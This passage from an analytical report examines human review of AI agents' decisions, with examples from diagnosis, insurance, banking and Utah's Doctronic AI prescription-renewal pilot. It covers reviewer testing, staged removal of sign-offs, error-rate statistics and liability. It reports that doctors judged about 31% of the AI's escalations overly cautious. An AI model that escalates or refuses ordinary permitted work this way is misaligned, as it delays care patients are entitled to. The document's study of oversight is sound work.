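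Both sides could agree on a test, since they disagree largely about how high d is and what it costs to raise it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite work arguing that, besides being present, a clinician needs relevant knowledge, room to think, authority over the decision and a real opportunity to intervene. They add that there is still little evidence that governance processes themselves reduce harm to patients. A firm that keeps human review should therefore test the review as well as the agent.

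### When the system outperforms the reviewer

Review becomes harder to justify when the agent is much better at the task than the person checking it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) presents MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that works like a panel of doctors who propose, debate and check diagnoses. Microsoft tested it on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

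An earlier paper on the project, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains how the test works. The doctor or AI system decides which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals information only on request. This is closer to real practice than a written case that lists all the important facts at the start.

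Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO was right in 83% of a set of hard cases, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. Generalist physicians were right in 36% when they could use textbooks and the internet, and in 22% when they could not. On more typical emergency cases, the tool scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The same article reports TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams would normally handle the hard cases. The gap might be smaller against them, but many patients see a generalist first.

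Suppose one of these generalists reviewed the system's diagnoses on the hard cases, 17% of which are wrong. Suppose also that the doctor corrected 36% of the errors, the same share of cases the doctor would get right alone. That is generous, because the system's errors probably fall on the hardest cases. Even so, by the formula, review would help only if the doctor overturned fewer than about 7% of the correct diagnoses. A doctor who would misdiagnose most of these cases alone would have to accept nearly all of the system's correct diagnoses while still correcting 36% of the wrong ones.

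Doctors can also ignore good advice from a system. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors with access to it scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. Doctors in the automation bias trials made the opposite mistake, so telling all reviewers to be more sceptical, or more trusting, would not help both groups.

In an April 2026 study using real records from 76 emergency cases at a Boston hospital, OpenAI's o1 model gave the exact or a very close diagnosis more often than two physicians, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI outperforms human physicians on emergency diagnoses*. The researchers called for trials that follow patients forward in time. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at the same hospital, 박 reports.

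Until such trials have results, a hospital could have the generalist check only that the records belong to the right patient, that the test results are recent and that the patient agrees to the treatment, instead of repeating the diagnosis. A specialist would be a better reviewer for doubtful diagnoses. The same division of work suits a bank whose agent traces complicated ownership better than a junior analyst does. The analyst can confirm that the documents are genuine and leave the difficult ownership chains to someone who understands trusts.

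### What reviewers see, and when

Reviewers may catch more mistakes if they form their own judgment before seeing the agent's. The intensive care doctors chose their own doses before they saw the AI's, and they stopped most of the dangerous recommendations. Every doctor in the study worked this way, so the study does not prove that judging first caused the good result. But writing down an answer first at least lets a reviewer notice when the agent's answer is different. A reviewer who sees the agent's answer first may look only for reasons to accept it.

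Judging every file from scratch would cancel most of the hours that the agent saves. A cheaper version is to ask for only the fact that decides the case. For the knee operation, the review could go like this:

1. The clinician sees the request, the coverage criteria and the relevant pages of the record, but not the agent's recommendation.
2. The clinician enters the number of weeks of physiotherapy that the record shows.
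3. The screen reveals the agent's figure and recommendation, and highlights any difference.
4. The clinician opens the original notes if the figures differ, then decides and records the reason.

This is most useful when the reviewer can answer the question well. Anyone who can read the notes can count weeks of physiotherapy, but a generalist's own diagnosis of a rare disease is a worse starting point, and requiring one could lead the doctor to overturn more of the agent's correct answers.

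Reviewers also need to see the sources behind each answer, and an explanation from the AI is a poor substitute. In the intensive care study, 19 of the doctors wore eye-tracking glasses. They looked at dangerous recommendations 37% more often than at safe ones, but they did not pay more attention to the explanations beside them or look back at the patient's chart or monitor more often. Together with the study of 457 clinicians, this is fairly good evidence against relying on explanations.

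The case for showing sources is more indirect. A doctor who must cross a room to check a chart may not bother, so the screen should show the relevant line of the record next to the agent's claim, along with the step log's list of checks that did not run. Researchers would need to compare reviewers with and without this display to learn how much it helps. A warning light based on other models' ratings could also help, given the result of Qazi and colleagues, as long as reviewers do not take a green light as permission to skip the source.

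### Measuring the reviewers

A firm could also measure d and f by planting errors, as in the trials. It can take old cases with known answers, insert realistic mistakes into some, and mix them all into the normal queue. Airport security does something similar. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags, and the officer is told afterwards that it was a test.

Suppose an insurer adds 50 files with a known error and 200 correct ones over a few months. Its clinicians catch 30 of the errors and wrongly change 4 of the correct files, so the estimates are d = 60% and f = 2%. Review then reduces errors if the agent is wrong in more than about 3.2% of cases. Even with 50 files, the estimate of d is rough (95% confidence interval about 46% to 74%), so the insurer should not rank individual clinicians on a few test files each.

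The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones. A missing owner is harder to notice than a misspelled name, so a bank that plants only misspellings will overestimate how well its analysts catch mistakes. The software must also keep test files from producing real letters or payments. Staff should know that tests take place, but not which files are tests. When someone misses an error, the first step should be to check the screen and the workload.

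Workload needs a limit because reviewers can't catch an error in a file they don't have time to open. The Cigna allegations are the extreme case. Time alone isn't enough, though, because the 44 physicians in the trial had 12 minutes per case and still followed bad advice. A firm could time careful reviews of a few dozen files, use the result to set a daily maximum, and check any approval that took less time than reading the page would. If files pile up, the firm should add reviewers or send them fewer files, because raising the daily maximum would only hide the shortage.

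Reviewers can also do less work without losing quality if they concentrate on the right cases. A Swedish trial that Sánchez describes assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI support cut the reading workload by 44%, and screening detected cancer in 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support. Mammography is a narrow task with a huge number of past cases, so a bank can't assume that its agent would sort risky customers from safe ones equally well.

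Finally, a firm should track how often reviewers override the agent, but that rate alone doesn't show whether they catch its mistakes. Suppose the agent is wrong in 5% of cases and two reviewers each change 2% of its outputs. One corrects only wrong answers, which lowers the error rate to 3%, while the other changes only correct answers, which raises it to 7%. The firm could tell them apart only by using the test files or rechecking the cases later.

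Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest monitoring how often reviewers override the agent, along with how long they spend checking and how often they agree with wrong advice. The firm should record these separately for approvals and denials and look into sudden changes. If overrides fall from 4% to 0.5% in the month after a software update, the agent may have improved, or the new screen may have made "approve" the easiest button to click. Setting a target for how often reviewers agree with the agent would make the measurements unreliable, because reviewers would start to protect their own figures.

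Reviewers can also lose the skill they need to override the agent correctly. In one study that Sánchez cites, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% of those they later did without it. The study compared two periods without a control group, so something else may explain part of the drop. As a precaution, a bank could have each analyst trace the owners of a few companies every month without the agent, and use the same files to check the agent's work.

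## Reducing or removing an approval in stages

Once a firm has tested its agent and measured how well its reviewers perform, it may decide that a sign-off is not worth the effort. Removing it all at once would be risky, because the tests may not resemble future cases. The firm can reduce the review gradually instead, and restore it if the agent does badly. Utah is trying this with prescription renewals, under a public agreement that shows how the stages work and how little the early results can prove.

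### Four stages

The agent usually starts by processing live cases alongside staff, but its output has no effect and staff decide without seeing it. Next, a person signs off on every output. After that, people sign off only on exceptions, and everything else takes effect without them. Finally, nobody signs off in advance, and staff check a sample afterwards. The agent can still escalate a case at any stage.

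| Stage | Evidence needed to start it | Who authorises it | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent works beside staff | It has passed tests on past cases | The process owner, once the validators agree | It acts outside its permissions, so the firm switches it off |
| Sign-off on every output | On live cases, it makes no more serious mistakes than staff do | The committee that approves the agent for use | Its error rate exceeds a limit set in advance |
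| Sign-off on exceptions | Enough cases of each type without a serious error, checked by reviewers who also catch planted errors | A risk or clinical committee, after a lawyer confirms that no rule or contract requires the sign-off | A serious error in a case nobody reviewed, or an untested change to the agent |
| Samples checked afterwards | A long period in which random checks of unreviewed cases find no serious error, and proof that staff can undo mistakes | The same committee, and the senior manager who answers for the process | A serious error in the sample, or a rise in complaints |

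For some work, such as medical-necessity denials in California, a person must always sign off on every output, so a firm has to choose the approval stage separately for each type of result.

The first stage gives the best evidence because staff reach their own answers without the agent's influence. It also gives the firm a baseline to compare the agent against. For example, experts might recheck 1,000 name matches and find that analysts wrongly cleared three people and the agent wrongly cleared two. The bank could not learn its analysts' error rate from the agent's results alone.

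The department that saves money by dropping a sign-off shouldn't authorise the change. Before the sign-off is dropped, the firm should write down what would cause it to be restored, because a manager who has enjoyed six months of shorter queues may treat the first serious error as a fluke. Restoring a sign-off should be easier than removing one, so any supervisor on duty could be allowed to restore it immediately, while only the committee could remove it again.

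Reports on agents at Goldman Sachs, BNY and Capital One describe systems that keep people in the loop, so they offer little guidance on when to remove human approval. Utah's pilot is a more useful guide to that decision, even for a bank.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

In January 2026 Utah announced that Doctronic, a company with a health chatbot and a network of doctors, would use AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls this the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI legally take part in decisions about renewals. A 2024 state law allows Utah to waive particular rules for one company for a limited time.

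The terms are in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The state's licensing division promises not to enforce certain rules on unlicensed practice, professional conduct and telehealth when Doctronic's software authorises a renewal. Other laws still apply, and patients keep their right to sue. The state's AI office or the company can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

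A state can't waive federal law, as the law professor Sara Gerke pointed out in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A company that relies on this signal is protected only while the FDA chooses not to intervene, and the FDA could change its position.

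A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity and sends a photo of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network with records of the drugs that pharmacies have dispensed.
3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. It recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or escalates the case to a doctor.
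5. The pharmacist receives a renewal marked as coming from AI, and can send it to a doctor if something looks wrong.

The pilot began with 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*. The software is not allowed to start a patient on a new drug or change a dose. The list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

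The agreement sets out three phases. Doctors review every decision for the first 250 patients before a renewal goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. They then check 5–10% of renewals each month. Utah's second phase is a useful addition to the usual sequence because it shows what the agent does alone before the state moves to checking a sample, although it can't protect a patient who has already taken the wrong pill.

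Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, but the signed agreement sets the number at 250 patients in total. The drug list has about nine classes, so the reported version would have required about 2,250 reviews. Under the agreement, the 250 patients are spread across 192 drugs, an average of about 1.3 patients per drug. The first phase can therefore test the software's general method but reveals almost nothing about most individual drugs.

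### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked Utah to suspend the pilot. The board had learned of the pilot only after it began. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a doctor has to reassess the patient at each renewal, because the dose may need adjusting or a new drug may interact with the old one.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, that Doctronic had to demonstrate consistent safety before each new phase, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. It added that the board's role is advisory and that its members should have acted in a public meeting. The doctor's review was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it did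 not answer the board's objection to the later phases, in which patients would get renewals before any doctor had looked at them. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

The state's better argument is that ordinary renewals are less careful than the board's letter suggests. The policy memorandum of 6 May describes clinics where a covering doctor works through a queue of requests with limited review of each patient. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's permission. Delay also does harm, and the memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. However, it concedes that missing information matters most in long-term conditions, which are the ones the pilot covers, and that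 a local pharmacist may know things about a customer that a chatbot doesn't.

The memorandum also shows why Utah should have consulted the board earlier. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the AI office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. It proposed extra questions about bleeding, regular doctor visits and current laboratory results for patients on blood thinners, and a recent blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. The list was supposed to exclude drugs that need routine monitoring, yet four months after launch the state was asking for tests for several drugs on it.

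Dropping the doctor's approval could also remove a check that nobody had listed as a control. According to the *JAMA Health Forum* commentary, doctors use an expiring prescription to bring patients in and check on their other health problems. Even a perfectly accurate renewal system would end some of those visits unless the state required them separately.

### The first five months of results

The state published results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out like this:

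| The AI's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 (91%) | 65 (9%), in which the doctor wanted more information |
| Escalate (280) | 193 (69%) | 87 (31%), which the doctor considered overly cautious |

A 97% agreement figure has also circulated. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that a second doctor reviewed the renewals the first had questioned, and that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all cases. The second doctor therefore sided with the AI in about 43 of the 65 disputed cases, and neither doctor approved the other 22 or so.

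This method can only raise the agreement rate, because the second doctor checked only the AI's apparent mistakes. If a second doctor had also reviewed a sample of the 655 undisputed renewals, some might have turned out to be wrong. The 91% figure is fairer to quote, although a request for more information doesn't prove that the renewal was a mistake.

Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small without giving a number, and reports that the state has started an independent review. This improves on the original plan, which the *JAMA Health Forum* commentary had criticised for lacking one.

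The state welcomed the AI's caution and said it was not rushing to reduce it. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. That might help many of the 87 patients whom the AI escalated unnecessarily. Tuning it would also change the agent, so the company would need to collect new evidence for the kinds of cases affected, as a bank would after a model update.

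Three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with the doctors as a minor-to-moderate risk at most. These results are reassuring about the AI and the doctors together, but much less so about the AI alone, because a doctor could stop any bad renewal before the patient received it.

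### The pilots that followed

Utah has since approved other companies, including Legion Health, whose AI may renew some psychiatric drugs, such as antidepressants, but must pass the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or signs of mania. For this pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy gives a target of more than 98% agreement between doctors and the AI on the first 250 requests, which doctors review in advance, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Doctronic's agreement lists agreement with doctors as a benchmark but sets no number. At 91%, or even 97%, Doctronic would miss Legion's first target.

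Nolla Health's pilot goes further by letting its AI issue a first prescription. It covers adults with non-severe acne, and the AI can choose only from creams and other topical treatments approved in advance. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, a doctor reviews the prescriptions daily after the AI has issued them, and later checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology reported in October 2026 that two more pilots had not yet begun. August AI would authorise routine refills, and Expect Fitness would design exercise plans for women who need pelvic floor therapy.

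Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three October pilots could eventually run without human review of each decision. Utah also brought in outside evaluators, according to Stevens (2026) in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. In *Healthcare AI*, an undated slide deck for the medical board, the state asked members to help assess about 40 further proposals.

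Despite this expansion, Doctronic itself was still in the first phase about seven months into the programme, according to Fierce Healthcare. The agreement's original 12 months ended in October 2026, and the state may extend it once, by up to 12 more. The delay reflects well on the state, because a schedule with fixed dates would have removed the doctors whether or not the evidence was ready.

### Agreement is not proof of correctness

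A reviewer who agrees with the agent may have missed the same thing. Utah's doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient didn't mention a recent diagnosis of kidney disease, neither the AI nor the doctor would know about it, and the case would count as agreement.

The AI office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record or arrange a free video appointment. It instead recommended only encouraging patients to accept one of these, partly because a requirement could exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. That may be the right choice for access to care, but it weakens the evidence. Reviewers could still obtain full records for a random sample of consenting patients and check how often the missing information would have changed the decision.

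Reviewers also tend to accept a machine's recommendation, and a doctor who approved everything without reading it would agree with the AI 100% of the time. Suppose an AI recommends 1,000 renewals, 20 of which are wrong, and the doctor catches 8 of those but also questions 10 correct ones. The doctor has agreed with 982 of the 1,000, or 98.2%, which would pass Legion's first target even though 12 wrong renewals went through.

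An AI may score worse when a careful doctor reviews it. The state's slides say that reviewers agree with Doctronic's AI about as often as they agree with each other, and the second doctor overruled the first in about two-thirds of the disputed renewals. If two competent doctors differ that often, even a very good AI would be unlikely to reach 98% agreement with either of them. A strict target could then lead a company to choose less demanding reviewers.

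It would be better to have independent doctors decide a sample of requests without seeing the AI's answer, then settle the differences using the full records. The state could also follow patients for several months and compare their side effects and hospital visits with those of similar patients who renewed through a clinic. A bank whose analysts already retrace the owners of some companies could also check a year later whether those accounts caused trouble, which takes longer than counting clicks on "approve" but measures what the bank wants to know.

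### How many clean cases are enough

Even with perfect reviewers, a run of good results proves less than people tend to expect. If an agent makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. It is close to 3 / *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

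| Cases with no serious error | Calculation | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 / 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 3 / 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 3 / 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 3 / 3,000 | 0.1% |

If Doctronic's first 250 patients each made one request and the AI made no serious errors, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%. If it also made none in the next 1,000 requests, that limit would fall to 0.24%, or 240 per 100,000 requests. Errors in recommended renewals matter most, but only 72% of requests led to one, so 250 requests would include about 180 renewals. Even with no serious errors in those 180, the true rate among renewals could be as high as 1.7%.

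These are upper limits, and the real rate may be far lower. Whether the limit is acceptable depends on the harm. A 3% limit after Nolla's first 100 patients may be tolerable for an acne cream, but it would be far too high for a blood thinner.

The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future ones, that the agent stays the same, and that reviewers would notice a serious error. All four assumptions are doubtful in Utah. For example, one patient may renew three drugs after giving the same wrong answer about their health, and the first people to sign up may be younger or more comfortable with technology than later ones.

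After one serious error, a firm needs about 4,750 cases instead of 3,000 to show a rate below 0.1%. It can't restart the count after each error and wait for 3,000 clean cases in a row, because with enough attempts even a bad agent will eventually have a lucky run.

An insurer with 1,000 requests a day would collect 3,000 cases in three days, though three days might not include many unusual ones. A bank with 20 new business customers a day would need 150 working days, or about seven months. If 1% of its applicants are owned through trusts, it would need 300,000 applications, or about 60 years, to collect 3,000 of them. The bank should therefore keep the sign-off for trusts and consider dropping it only for common, simple types of company.

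Checking samples afterwards can't replace this evidence, because a small random sample misses most errors. If an agent made one serious error a month, a doctor who reviewed 5% of its renewals would find one about every 20 months. The doctor could find more errors with the same effort by checking a larger share of blood thinner renewals and a smaller share of allergy tablet renewals, and by reviewing every case that led to a complaint or a hospital visit.

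### Who is liable when nobody signs

If no person signs an AI system's decision, a patient may not know whom to sue over an error. The Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that US courts have not settled who is liable for such errors, mostly because nobody has asked them to yet. The same article reports that Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

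Doctronic initially stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Medical Economics reported a fee of $4 per renewal, so a patient would have needed more than 50 renewals in six months to claim more than $200. In May the AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for claims over AI renewals, because the company was in effect exercising clinical judgement. The state's slides later listed changes to the terms among the improvements to the pilot.

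A renewal can also carry a doctor's name even though no doctor made the decision. Utah's agreement protects doctors from state discipline if they are only the named prescriber. It doesn't take away a patient's right to sue, and a court might have to decide whether such a doctor owed the patient anything. A doctor should be wary of agreeing to be named on those terms, since the pharmacy and the patient may reasonably assume that the doctor looked at the case.

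Removing a signature changes less in a bank, because most of the duties fall on the bank itself. It can't defend itself by saying that no employee approved an account.

The firm can preserve some accountability by having a named person sign the decision to stop reviewing. The signed document should state the evidence, the remaining risk, the types of case covered and the conditions for resuming review. In the UK, a senior manager could use it to show that they took reasonable steps. It would also show who chose to accept a 0.24% error rate, for which no junior reviewer should be held responsible.

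### Keeping enough skilled staff to go back

A firm can reverse a stage only if it still has people who can do the work. Suppose an insurer's clinicians spend 100 hours a day reviewing every file, and the insurer cuts this to 50 by letting its agent approve the simple requests. If the insurer then lets half the clinicians go and a software update makes the agent unreliable, it immediately needs another 50 hours of review a day, or more than eight extra clinicians if each reviews for six hours a day. If it has to switch the agent off, the shortage is much worse, because staff also have to go back to preparing the files themselves.

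Those who remain may also be out of practice, as the drop in colonoscopy detection after doctors began using AI suggests. Reviewing only exceptions doesn't prepare people well for ordinary work. An analyst who sees only trusts and long chains of companies may forget what a normal application looks like, and would then be less likely to notice something odd in a supposedly normal one.

New staff have a bigger problem, because they haven't yet learned the skill. Analysts have traditionally learned on simple files before moving on to difficult ones, but the agent takes over the simple files first. In ten years, the bank might have nobody who can judge its exceptions. It could have trainees complete a share of the simple files without the agent. Once an experienced analyst has checked their answers, the bank could also use them to measure the agent's performance.

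The insurer should include this work in the cost of removing the sign-off. It could also practise restoring human review once or twice a year by switching the agent off for a day and timing how long staff take to clear the files. If it can't meet its legal deadlines that day, it has removed more review than it can restore.
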